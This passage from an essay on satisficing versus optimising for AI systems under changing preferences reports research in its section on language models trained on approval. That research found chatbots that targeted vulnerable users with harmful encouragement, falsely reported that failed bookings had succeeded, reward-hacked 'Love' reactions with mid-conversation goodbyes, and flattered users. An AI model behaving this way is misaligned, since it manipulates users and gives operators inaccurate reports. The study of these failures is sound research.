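Inaction is harder to defend in another example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Her example uses exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so unambiguous desirability forbids every nudge. The paper suggests that when the condition permits nothing, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That would rule out a trainer that many people might be glad to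 have. What counts as inaction also isn't always obvious, because a recommender has to show something. The clickbait example treats ordinary news as the inactive choice, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and societies function despite impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. They don't define "acceptable", but one possible definition is that each version of a person loses no more than a fixed amount compared with inaction. A tolerance of 110 points over ten steps would let the trainer nudge Diana once, but it would also let the recommender show Bob one piece of conspiracy content. Someone would still have to decide which kinds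 of influence the tolerance should cover.

### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what chatbots learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

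Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and it told customers that their bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, by describing them as gullible or overdependent and having them reward the chatbot for encouragement. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, this version scored the same as the original model.

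The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Another remedy used a second language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This stopped the lying in the booking conversations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

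Since the researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, the experiment can't show how common such users are. It also only partly tests preference change, because the susceptible therapy users already wanted encouragement. The advice conversations are closer to Bob's case, because a user who took the risky action had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly, though the researchers call this setup unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten proved unstable. There is some evidence that results from simulated users carry over to real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that a model trained to write product descriptions for simulated customers also became better at selling to human participants.

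Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They added its score to the training reward, alongside helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. They compared three versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

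| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave Love reactions to friendly closing messages, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight started saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, which is clear reward hacking. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a chatbot might be especially able to influence users, but the study did not measure whether users changed. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could maximise Love reactions only among replies with a high helpfulness score, which would make helpfulness a threshold instead of one term in a sum.

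In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

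Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where the chatbot had distorted users' actions or value judgements, and those users often expressed regret. Someone who has accepted a false belief will judge the conversation by that belief, so approval is least useful as a warning when the influence has worked. These are correlations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply.

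Approval from users may also have less effect on training than the ratings suggest. Developers often train on the scores of a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for its score did not change the rate of problematic replies much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when sycophancy increases after training on human feedback, it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

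Approval can also be misleading when nobody's opinions change. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people used chatbots with different personas for everyday tasks. Personas that were much less accurate under pressure from the user got better ratings for respect and satisfaction than one that put accuracy first. Naveed and Fain detected no difference in how often users changed their opinions. This is an ordinary proxy failure, and an objective that protected people's original preferences would not fix it.

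### Putting preference change into the objective

A defender of maximising can reply that these systems had the wrong objective. *Position* (2026) calls for models optimised for people's well-being instead of their short-term approval, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a warning. If influence on preferences matters, designers could include it in the objective and keep maximising.

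Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule U that scores a complete history of situations, cognitive states and actions, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policies. The construction stores the history in the state and gives the whole reward at the end. Changing preferences therefore don't make maximising incoherent, just as performativity doesn't rule out a performative optimum. But the designers still have to choose U, which involves several decisions.

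They must say which version of the person judges each step. Adding θ to the state doesn't settle this. The most obvious reading of the resulting objective is real-time reward, which led the system to influence Bob.

They also need a way to compare scores between versions. Natural Bob could object more strongly when the horizon is longer, since more is at stake. If he scored the first step at −1,000, a ten-step plan to influence him would no longer be worthwhile. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the scores give no basis for deciding where this should stop.

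Then they must decide which changes are legitimate. Because Bob and Diana have identical numbers, no rule that uses only the numbers can both protect Bob from conspiracy content and let the trainer nudge Diana. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that expressed preferences can look equally well satisfied whether a system respected people's agency or shaped what they came to want. A rating alone doesn't show why someone changed, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on the reason. A change should usually count if it comes from working out what one really thinks, but perhaps not if it comes from no longer considering all the information.

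Finally, the objective requires data on how each version of a person would judge each action, how actions move people from one version to another, and, if natural change is the reference point, how people would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn the first two by pooling data from many people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state judge alike. This works only if someone in the data has already gone through each relevant change. People also influence one another, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds patterns in whole populations that models of individual users can't easily predict.

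Better data would not be enough, because Carroll and colleagues assumed they knew all the reward functions and their dynamics and still found a failure for each of their eight objectives. In a narrow setting, designers may be able to make the remaining choices sensibly. A fitness app could ask people beforehand whether they want nudges when they are tired, and give that answer priority. These choices are much harder with a general assistant, which may influence someone's politics, friendships and career in the same week.

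Unambiguous desirability also requires knowing how each version of the person would judge the policy, so it doesn't avoid the problem of data. But each version only has to compare the policy with inaction on its own scale, so designers don't have to weigh one version's points against another's or decide which version is the real person. The drawback is that the system may often do nothing.

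## What satisficing is and how it differs from cheaper optimising

A limit on how much each version of a person may lose, like the one that would let Diana's trainer nudge her once, separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't identify the best. Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in two papers in the 1950s. He was arguing against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all the options and their consequences, ranks every outcome consistently, and can calculate which option is best.

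### Searching until something is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform the calculations that optimising requires in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they may instead sort outcomes into two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, the seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon calls this threshold the aspiration level, a term from psychology.

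When actions could have several outcomes, Simon's rule is to look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Chess players do something similar when they look for a move that leads to a clearly won position however the opponent replies. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100. The approach also works for goals that have no common unit. A job seeker can set one level for salary and another for climate, without deciding how many dollars a warmer winter is worth.

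Simon suggested, in terms he admitted were vague, that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If a search keeps failing, the level drops until an option passes. The searcher can also respond to a failed search by considering more options, and Simon describes an organism that relies mainly on this response as more persistent. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, describes used-car dealers who start with a high price, hold it for a fixed time and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. Two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer. A level that moves like this is less useful as a standard for a deployed system, so "threshold" here means a level that people fix in advance.

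Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the second paper, in 1956, which focused more on the environment than on the chooser. He imagined a simple organism that needs only food. It wanders until it sees some, then goes straight to it. Suppose, for example, that food lies at one point in 10,000, each step brings 1,000 new points into view, and the organism can take 100 steps between meals. The chance that it sees no food in that time is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So it can survive without comparing one meal with another. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, shows how much vision and fairly direct movement matter when food is rare.

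### Four rules that resemble satisficing

Several forms of optimising also use a threshold or stop short of the best option. Suppose a video service has six candidate recommenders and tests them in alphabetical order. Its threshold is an expected 22 valued minutes per visit.

| Candidate | Expected valued minutes | Chance of at least 22 after release | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 60% | 5 cents |
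| B | 26.5 | 80% | 6 cents |
| C | 28.5 | 85% | 6 cents |
| D | 29.5 | 75% | 5 cents |
| E | 24 | 95% | 4 cents |
| F | 22.5 | 55% | 9 cents |

A team that satisfices chooses A and stops testing, while a team that maximises valued minutes, however much testing that takes, chooses D. The four rules that people confuse with satisficing each lead to a different choice.

One is to maximise the expected score minus the loss from searching. Suppose the team knows beforehand that expected scores are equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30, and that the delay from each test is as bad as losing 0.8 valued minutes per visit. If the best score so far is a, one more test will raise it by (30 − a)²/20 on average. This equals 0.8 when a is 26, so the team should stop at B. Radner notes in *Satisficing* (1975) that the best search policy takes the form of an aspiration level in some simple problems,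 but not in other fairly simple ones.

If each test meant a loss of 3.2 minutes instead, the optimal level would be 22, and the team would take A just as a satisficer does. But the optimal level depends on the loss per test. The satisficer's 22 might be what the service needs to keep its subscribers, and a smaller loss per test wouldn't change that. Simon derived the optimal acceptance price for a house, which on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. He pointed out that calculating this price requires almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers, which sellers rarely have.

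Approximate optimising means getting within a set distance of the maximum. If the highest possible score is 30, a team that wants to be within 5% of it can stop at C. Because this standard depends on the maximum, C would no longer be close enough if a new technique made scores of 40 possible, but A would still reach 22.

A team could also maximise revenue among candidates with at least 22 expected valued minutes, and would then choose F. This rule sets a threshold for valued minutes but optimises only revenue. Han and colleagues' idea of maximising Love reactions among sufficiently helpful replies has the same form. Simon explains the difference between satisficing and optimising using linear programming, a method for planning with limited resources. A feasible plan meets every constraint, and an optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest payoff. To satisfice on the payoff, the planner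 adds a minimum payoff as another constraint and accepts any feasible plan.

Finally, a team could choose the candidate most likely to reach 22, which is E. Artinger and colleagues describe an early model of this kind, proposed by the economist Karl Borch in 1968, in which a decision-maker tries to minimise the chance of bankruptcy. The rule amounts to maximising expected utility when outcomes at or above the threshold are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Someone following it always has a reason to make success a little more certain, which matters for AI agents that can keep taking precautions. A satisficer could instead require only a 60% chance of success, which A meets.

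### Which acceptable coin model to use

In the coin example, where the true rate of heads responds to the forecast, suppose the threshold is a performative risk of at most 0.20. The risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², so every θ from 1/6 to 1/2 meets the threshold. At θ = 1/2, the model forecasts a 100% chance of heads when X is 1, although the true rate is 80%.

A satisficing team's starting point determines which of these models it ends up with. A team that starts at 0 and retrains will move to 0.2, find that the loss is 0.194, and stop. A team that starts at 1/2 will never retrain, even though its model makes every prediction with certainty and gets one in five wrong. The team therefore needs a second criterion for choosing among the models that pass the threshold.

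| Second criterion | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True rate when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least influence on the outcome | 1/6 | 67% | 73% | 0.200 |
| Calibration | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest loss | 1/3 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

Choosing the model with the lowest loss gives the performatively optimal model again, which makes the threshold redundant. Choosing by calibration, which means that forecasts match the true rates, gives the stable model. Calibration is a sensible criterion if people will read the forecast as a probability and act on it, but it can't always distinguish between models. In Miller and colleagues' example where the average outcome equals the prediction under every model, all the models are equally well calibrated on average. Calibration can also be the wrong priority, as in the hospital example, where a miscalibrated forecast prevented every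 readmission.

The model with the least influence raises the true rate by only 3.3 percentage points from the 70% that an uninformative forecast of 50% would produce. But its forecast is 6.7 points too low, and its loss is at the limit, so any fall in μ, the feature's own effect, would push it over. Minimising influence suits a forecaster who shouldn't change the outcome, such as an election pollster, but not a school district that forecasts dropouts in order to prevent them.

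Picking the best-calibrated model among those that pass also maximises one metric subject to a limit on another, as choosing F for its revenue does. A team that wants to avoid this can set a threshold for calibration too. If forecasts must be within 5 percentage points of the true rate, every θ from about 0.19 to 0.31 passes both tests. The team can then choose among these models at random or for convenience. The choice matters less because the true rate when X is 1 varies only from about 74% to 76% across them.

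### Known risks and uncertain environments

If people know every option, every possible outcome and all the probabilities, and searching further takes no time or effort, they have little reason to settle for an option that is good enough. Artinger and colleagues call this situation risk and agree that optimising is the right standard for it. They argue that satisficing can do better under uncertainty, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance, and in problems too large to solve exactly.

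Their explanation relies on a standard result about prediction:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error.

Bias is a method's systematic error, averaged over the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A simple rule may have more bias than a complex model but predict better because its variance is lower. One example is dividing an investment equally among 25 assets. The standard method for calculating an optimal portfolio would need about 250 years of stock data to outperform an equal split. Another rule predicts that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. Across 60 datasets, it beat logistic regression and random forests, two more complex statistical methods.

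These results support simple rules more than satisficing. The equal split has no threshold, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge, and the customer rule applies its threshold to the time since the last purchase, not to its own accuracy. Their review also cites a study of 63 datasets in which the advantage of simple rules vanished as the training data grew, and a large video service has plenty of data. They caution that the bias–variance argument depends on a stable population, which performativity rules out.

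Simon said in his Nobel lecture that decision-makers can find either optimal solutions for a simplified world or satisfactory solutions for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. A team that calculates a performatively optimal model takes the first approach, because it has to assume a particular response to deployment.

Radner gives a case where a rule of thumb needs far less information than an optimal plan. A manager is responsible for several activities but can work on only one at a time. Each tends to improve with attention and decline without it. The rule, "putting out fires", is to always work on whichever activity is doing worst, so the manager needs to know only how each one is doing now. Suppose each activity gains 3 units a day on average with attention and loses 1 without. Keeping one steady takes a quarter of the manager's time, so the manager can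 maintain three with time to spare, but not five. Radner reports that if any rule gives the manager some chance of keeping every activity above zero for ever, putting out fires does too, though the result doesn't show that it gives the best chance.

### Robust satisficing and info-gap theory

Simon recommended satisficing because people have limited time and computing power. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that even someone with unlimited computing power should satisfice when probabilities have no firm basis, because calculation can't supply the missing information. For example, someone who needs a million dollars for retirement should look for the investment that would yield that amount under the widest range of conditions, rather than the one with the highest expected return.

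This is robust satisficing, and its formal version is Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory. The theory starts with a best estimate û of an uncertain quantity u and a required level of performance r. The robustness of option d is

α(d, r) = the largest distance α such that d achieves at least r for every u within α of û.

The chooser takes the option with the greatest robustness. In the coin example, suppose the engineers estimate μ at 0.2 but don't know how wrong that estimate is, and they require a loss of at most 0.20. The stable and optimal models both meet this requirement until μ falls below 0.175. The most robust model lies between them, at θ = 0.289, and meets the requirement until μ falls below 0.173.

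Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the chooser is still maximising something, namely robustness. They also recommend using robustness to choose between options that look about equally good, as a student's best few colleges often do. Used this way, robustness would be a second criterion, like calibration and least influence.

Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, responded in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that the theory measures robustness only in the neighbourhood of the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0, but the true value could be anywhere from −100 to 100. One option is acceptable only between −3 and 3, while another is acceptable everywhere except between 1 and 2. The first has a robustness of 3 and the second has a robustness of 1, so the first ranks higher under the theory even though it fails across 97% of the range. This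 is a serious problem if the estimate is poor, as it will be when nobody has measured how people respond to a model. If engineers have a reasonable estimate from earlier deployments, checking how far it could be wrong is still useful.

Sniedovich also denies that the approach is new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* presents theorems to show that it is a simple case of maximin, Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose each choice combines an option with a distance α. The payoff is α if the option passes everywhere within that distance and zero if it fails anywhere. The choice with the best worst-case payoff then contains the most robust option. Schwartz and colleagues call worst-case reasoning only "a kind of cousin" of their approach, partly because people sometimes can't say what the worst case would be.

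Another complaint is that the theory takes r as given, even though a stricter requirement generally reduces robustness. If the engineers accepted a loss of 0.22, the most robust coin model would be θ = 0.224, which would pass until μ fell below 0.134. They can't sensibly set the threshold without considering this trade-off.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2021) ask in *Tough enough?* whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. A wide range of conditions may sound reassuring because it seems likely to include the true one. Schwartz and colleagues maintain that no probabilities are needed. If one college has three biologists in a student's field and another has one, the first can lose more of them and still be acceptable. This comparison works when the changes are of the same kind. Comparing the loss of a professor with the student's loss of interest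 in biology requires a common scale, which is hard to choose without some view of which changes are likely.

### Philosophical objections

Simon anticipated the most common objection to satisficing, which is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 for a house to $16,000 even if both prices were very satisfactory. He replied that the seller may not receive both offers at once, and that a yes-or-no payoff may be a good approximation if the value of extra money to the seller falls quickly. Neither reply answers the objection if the seller has both offers at once and wants the extra $9,000.

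The philosopher Michael Slote defends taking less even when getting more takes no extra effort. On this view, someone who is content after lunch can reasonably turn down a snack they would enjoy. Others accept satisficing only as a means to the best result overall, for example because it saves time for something more important. *We Are Optimizers* takes this view and argues for a less demanding idea of optimising, in which an optimal decision needn't be perfect. Michael Byron's *Satisficing and optimality* (1998) discusses the common belief that practical reason is about finding means to ends. If that is right, it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly choose the worse of two equally easy means.

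We don't need Slote's stronger claim for learned systems, because a higher score on a proxy usually has a drawback. The optimal coin model, for example, gets its slightly lower loss by being overconfident. Anyone who wants honest forecasts has a reason to reject that improvement, and someone who maximises overall could reject it too. If the objective included everything that mattered and a better option had no drawback, turning it down would be hard to justify.

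Ben Bradley objects to satisficing in ethics because it lets people go out of their way to make things worse, provided the result is still good enough. The coin threshold has the same flaw, since a team could replace its calibrated model with the one that forecasts 100%, raising the loss from 0.1875 to 0.20, and still meet it. A second criterion or a rule against replacing a model with a worse one would prevent this.

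Some thresholds come from an existing need, such as staying solvent or keeping a dose below a toxic level, so critics' further complaint that thresholds are arbitrary doesn't apply to them. Where there is no such need, Simon's method of adjusting the threshold with experience offers some guidance, but a team that tightens the threshold after every success will drift towards maximising. If the coin team tightened its limit from 0.20 to 0.185, the calibrated model would fail. Maximising also involves arbitrary choices, since someone has to choose the objective, its weights and the time horizon.

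The last objection is that any coherent agent maximises something, so satisficing isn't a real alternative. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that if two gambles are equally good, mixing each with the same third gamble leaves them equally good.

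A threshold on expected scores can violate this condition. Suppose a service regards all models with at least 22 expected valued minutes as equally good, so models that score 30 and 22 are tied. If it combines each with a third model that scores 20, splitting visits evenly, the averages become 25 and 21, and only the first combination meets the threshold. The theorem therefore counts against satisficers of this kind, if they accept its conditions. In practice, the service can limit the problem by applying its threshold to everything it deploys as a whole.

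Every system also maximises something in a trivial sense, because we can always define a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. We can define this function only after we know the system's behaviour, so it doesn't help us design the system. The coin team that stopped at θ = 0.2 maximised such a function but still deployed a different model from a team that searched for the lowest performative risk.

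## Whether a threshold is easier to meet than a maximum as conditions change

A team that satisfices can stop searching once an option meets its threshold, so it should need less data than a team that wants the best option. Researchers have examined this idea using the multi-armed bandit, a simple model of learning by trial and error. At each step, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. Each arm has an average reward, which the learner can estimate only by choosing that arm.

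For example, a video service might pick a recommender for each batch of visits and record the average valued minutes per visit. Staying with a familiar recommender brings in minutes now, while trying another shows whether it might be better.

### Measuring what the learner loses

A learner's regret is the total reward it loses over T steps compared with some standard. Here, μ_t(a) is the average reward of arm a at step t, a_t is the arm the learner chooses, and S is the threshold.

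| Measure | Standard of comparison | Expected total over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | The best arm, with average μ*, when the averages never change | Σ (μ* − μ(a_t)) |
| Dynamic regret | The best arm at each step | Σ (max over a of μ_t(a) − μ_t(a_t)) |
| Satisficing regret | The threshold | Σ max(0, S − μ_t(a_t)) |

Suppose three recommenders average 21, 22.5 and 24 valued minutes, and the threshold is 22. Using the middle one for a batch adds 1.5 to ordinary regret but nothing to satisficing regret. A surplus in one batch doesn't make up for a shortfall in another, so a service that alternates between the best and the worst recommender adds 1 to its satisficing regret every second batch, even though it averages 22.5 minutes.

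If at least one arm reaches the threshold at each step, the shortfall from the threshold is never larger than the gap to the best arm. Satisficing regret is therefore never larger than dynamic regret. By this measure, a reachable threshold is never harder to meet than the maximum, though the comparison does not show how much easier it is.

### When nothing changes

Without advance information about the rewards, ordinary regret must grow at least in proportion to log T. An arm may do badly in its first few trials by chance, so the learner has to try it again from time to time to check.

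Satisficing regret can stay below a fixed limit for ever if some arm's average exceeds the threshold, as Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) prove in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. Their simplest algorithm, Simple-Sat, tries every arm once. After that, it picks the arm with the highest average so far if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks at random. Let Δ_i be the amount by which arm i falls short and Δ* the amount by which the best arm exceeds the threshold. The total expected shortfall is at most the sum, over all arms below the threshold, of

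Δ_i + 2/Δ_i + 2Δ_i/Δ*².

Suppose recommender G averages 22.5 minutes, recommender H averages 21.5, and results vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The limit on the total loss over all batches is then 8.5 minutes, the same as the loss from using H 17 times. If G averaged only 22.05 minutes, the limit would be about 405. Michel and colleagues leave open whether a small margin has to increase the loss this much.

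The learner does well here because it collects most of its data on the arm it is using. If H looks good by luck, the learner soon discovers H's true average by using it, whereas an optimising learner also needs data on arms it isn't using. Testing both recommenders for a while and then committing to one for ever would not work, because even a small chance of picking H means an expected loss in every later batch. Reverdy and colleagues claimed in 2017 that satisficing regret must also grow as log T, but Michel and colleagues point out that the proof requires the learner to find every arm above the threshold, when one is enough.

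Low ambition is only part of the explanation. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a rule that picks the arm with the highest value of

number of times chosen × (average reward so far − threshold).

Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. With a threshold of 0.7, their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the learner explores the arm it has tried less. With a threshold of 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the arm it has tried more.

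This rule's ordinary regret is also finite if the threshold lies halfway between the averages of the best and second-best arms. (The proof uses some approximations, which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi check by simulation.) Only the best arm meets that threshold, so satisficing and optimising coincide, yet regret still stops growing. Much of the advantage therefore comes from knowing in advance a number that separates acceptable arms from unacceptable ones.

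### Two recommenders that swap places

This advantage is easily lost when conditions change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, divide the T steps into L segments. The arms' averages change only between segments, and at least one arm's average always exceeds the threshold. If the learner knew when the changes would happen, it could restart a stationary algorithm each time, and its total shortfall would grow only with L. Without that knowledge, the lowest achievable shortfall grows as L log T, even if there is only one change (L = 2).

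The hard case has two arms, one Δ above the threshold and the other Δ below, which swap places at every change. For any learner, the worst-case shortfall is at least a constant times

L log(Δ²T/L) / Δ,

provided that L is at least 2 and Δ²T is at least 13L.

Suppose G and H will swap once at an unknown time during a million batches. A service using G has to distinguish a real fall from a run of bad luck. If it reacts to short runs, it will raise many false alarms, and each one may send it to H while H is still below the threshold. To keep false alarms rare over a longer period, it needs more evidence before switching. The amount of evidence grows with log T, and after a real swap the service loses half a minute per batch while collecting it. In the stationary case, old evidence in favour of G always remains valid.

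In their proof, Zhang and colleagues measure this evidence as information. If the change could have happened at any of n times, identifying the right one takes on the order of log n units of information, and n can grow almost in proportion to T/L. Let p be the probability, given everything the learner has observed, that its chosen arm is below the threshold. The next reward then provides at most 4Δ²p units, so a learner that is almost certain its arm is good gains almost no information by using it. To locate the change, any learner must use the wrong arm for on the order of (log n)/Δ² steps, losing Δ each time.

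### Certifying a leader and testing it

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose shortfall grows at the L log T rate. It keeps a list of rewards for each arm.

1. While there is no leader, the algorithm tries the arms in turn and adds each reward to that arm's list.
2. After each reward, it averages the arm's last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards, as far back as the list goes. It subtracts an error margin from each average and keeps the highest result. If that reaches the threshold, the arm becomes the leader and its list starts again from empty.
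3. While there is a leader, the algorithm always chooses it. It averages the leader's recent rewards in the same way, but adds the margin and keeps the lowest result. If that is below the threshold, it drops the leader, empties the list and returns to step 1.

For a window of w rewards, the margin is

√(2(4 log T + log K) / w).

With two arms and a million steps, this is about 10.6/√w. It falls below half a minute after about 450 batches, so the algorithm will usually use the 512-batch window to certify G. After a swap, it needs about as many batches to detect that G has fallen, and the shortfall over that time is around 250 minutes. It then alternates between G and H until H passes, which adds about 250 minutes. Each swap therefore produces a shortfall of about 500 minutes, whereas the total in the stationary case is at most 8.5 minutes, however long the algorithm runs.

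The recent windows are essential because Simple-Sat averages an arm's whole history, which makes it slow to reflect a change. If G spent 500,000 batches at 22.5 minutes and then fell to 21.5, its average would take another 500,000 batches to fall to 22, and the shortfall by then would be 250,000 minutes.

### Comparing the growth rates

The best known algorithms for dynamic regret achieve a rate of √(LT), apart from logarithmic factors. With a million steps and 10 segments, L log T is about 138 and √(LT) is about 3,162. Both figures ignore constants, and they measure different losses, since a learner with no shortfall may still be far from the best arm.

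The figure of 138 also leaves out the gap to the threshold, whereas the √(LT) rate holds however small the gaps are. Dividing by a gap of 0.5 gives 276, but dividing by a gap of 0.01 gives about 13,800. The guaranteed advantage therefore disappears when the arms lie very close to the threshold. Even then, the threshold is no harder to meet than the maximum, because satisficing regret can't exceed dynamic regret.

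The advantage also depends on changes being rare. If there are still 10 segments after 100 million steps, the two figures rise to 184 and 31,623. If the environment instead keeps changing every 100,000 steps, they rise to about 18,400 and 316,000. Both figures then grow roughly in proportion to time, so even the satisficing learner keeps accumulating losses.

### Changes that do and don't cross the threshold

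Zhang and colleagues identify a special case in which the total shortfall of Simple-Sat is again bounded, and the bound depends on neither T nor L. One arm must stay above the threshold throughout, and no arm may fall from above the threshold to below it. These conditions are sufficient, though perhaps not necessary.

For example, the averages of three recommenders might move between 23, 24 and 25 minutes every week, so that the best one keeps changing. A service that maximises has to switch each time, but a service with a threshold of 22 can keep using any of the three. If it raised the threshold to 23.5, recommenders would keep crossing it, and the service would have to switch whenever the one it was using fell below. A threshold is therefore much easier to meet when it is well below what the options usually achieve, but the service may then settle for fewer minutes than it could have.

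Other changes make the maximum easier to follow than a threshold. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) simulated two arms whose rewards shared a fast fluctuation and also had slower fluctuations of their own. Over 1,000 steps, the rewards were extremely volatile, but the better arm changed only five times. The shared fluctuation had almost no effect on how well several algorithms tracked the better arm.

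A fixed threshold lacks this protection. If the threshold were the arms' long-run average, both arms in this example would be below it a third of the time. A new rival service, as in the first section's example, could also push every recommender below 22 minutes without changing which one is best.

### Thresholds that no option reaches

If no arm reaches the threshold, satisficing regret grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does, but the learner can still try to keep ordinary regret low. Michel and colleagues' second algorithm, Sat-UCB, does this. It picks any arm whose average so far reaches the threshold. If there is none, it picks at random among arms whose average plus an error margin reaches the threshold. If there are none of those either, it picks the arm with the highest average plus margin, as the standard optimising algorithm UCB1 does.

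Sat-UCB's satisficing regret stays bounded if some arm exceeds the threshold, and its ordinary regret grows only as log T if none does. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for adding a similar threshold test to other optimising algorithms while keeping their ordinary regret guarantees when no arm reaches the threshold.

Without such a fallback, exploration may never stop. For example, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule might have a threshold of 1 and two arms with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Each use of the better arm lowers the value the rule assigns it by 0.1 on average, and each use of the worse arm lowers its value by 0.5. The rule always picks the arm with the higher value, so it eventually uses the worse arm once for every five uses of the better one. Its average reward per step therefore stays about 0.067 below that of always using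 the better arm.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, test a version that lowers the threshold as evidence accumulates, much as aspiration levels fall after a failed search in Simon's account. Let r_g be the highest average so far, and let r_j be the average of another arm j after n_j trials. The rule calculates

τ_j = exp(−n_j D_j) and

S_j = r_g + (r_g − r_j) × τ_j / (1 − τ_j).

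D_j measures how poorly arm j's record fits the assumption that its true average is r_g, so τ_j shrinks as evidence against the arm accumulates. The new threshold is the lower of the original threshold and the highest S_j. With observed averages of 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold is still 1 after two trials of the worse arm. It falls to 0.934 after five and 0.902 after ten.

In 1,000 simulations with eight arms and an initial threshold of 1, ordinary regret grew linearly when the threshold was fixed. The adjusted rule had much less regret and also did better than a variant of Sat-UCB. But the arms' averages never changed in these simulations, and the guarantee of finite regret doesn't apply to the adjusted rule.

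The adjusted threshold also never falls below the highest average so far, so it becomes a useful way of finding the maximum but no longer describes what is good enough. If a service needs 22 minutes to keep its subscribers and its best recommender delivers 20, lowering the threshold to 20 won't keep them.

### Learning less when knowledge soon expires

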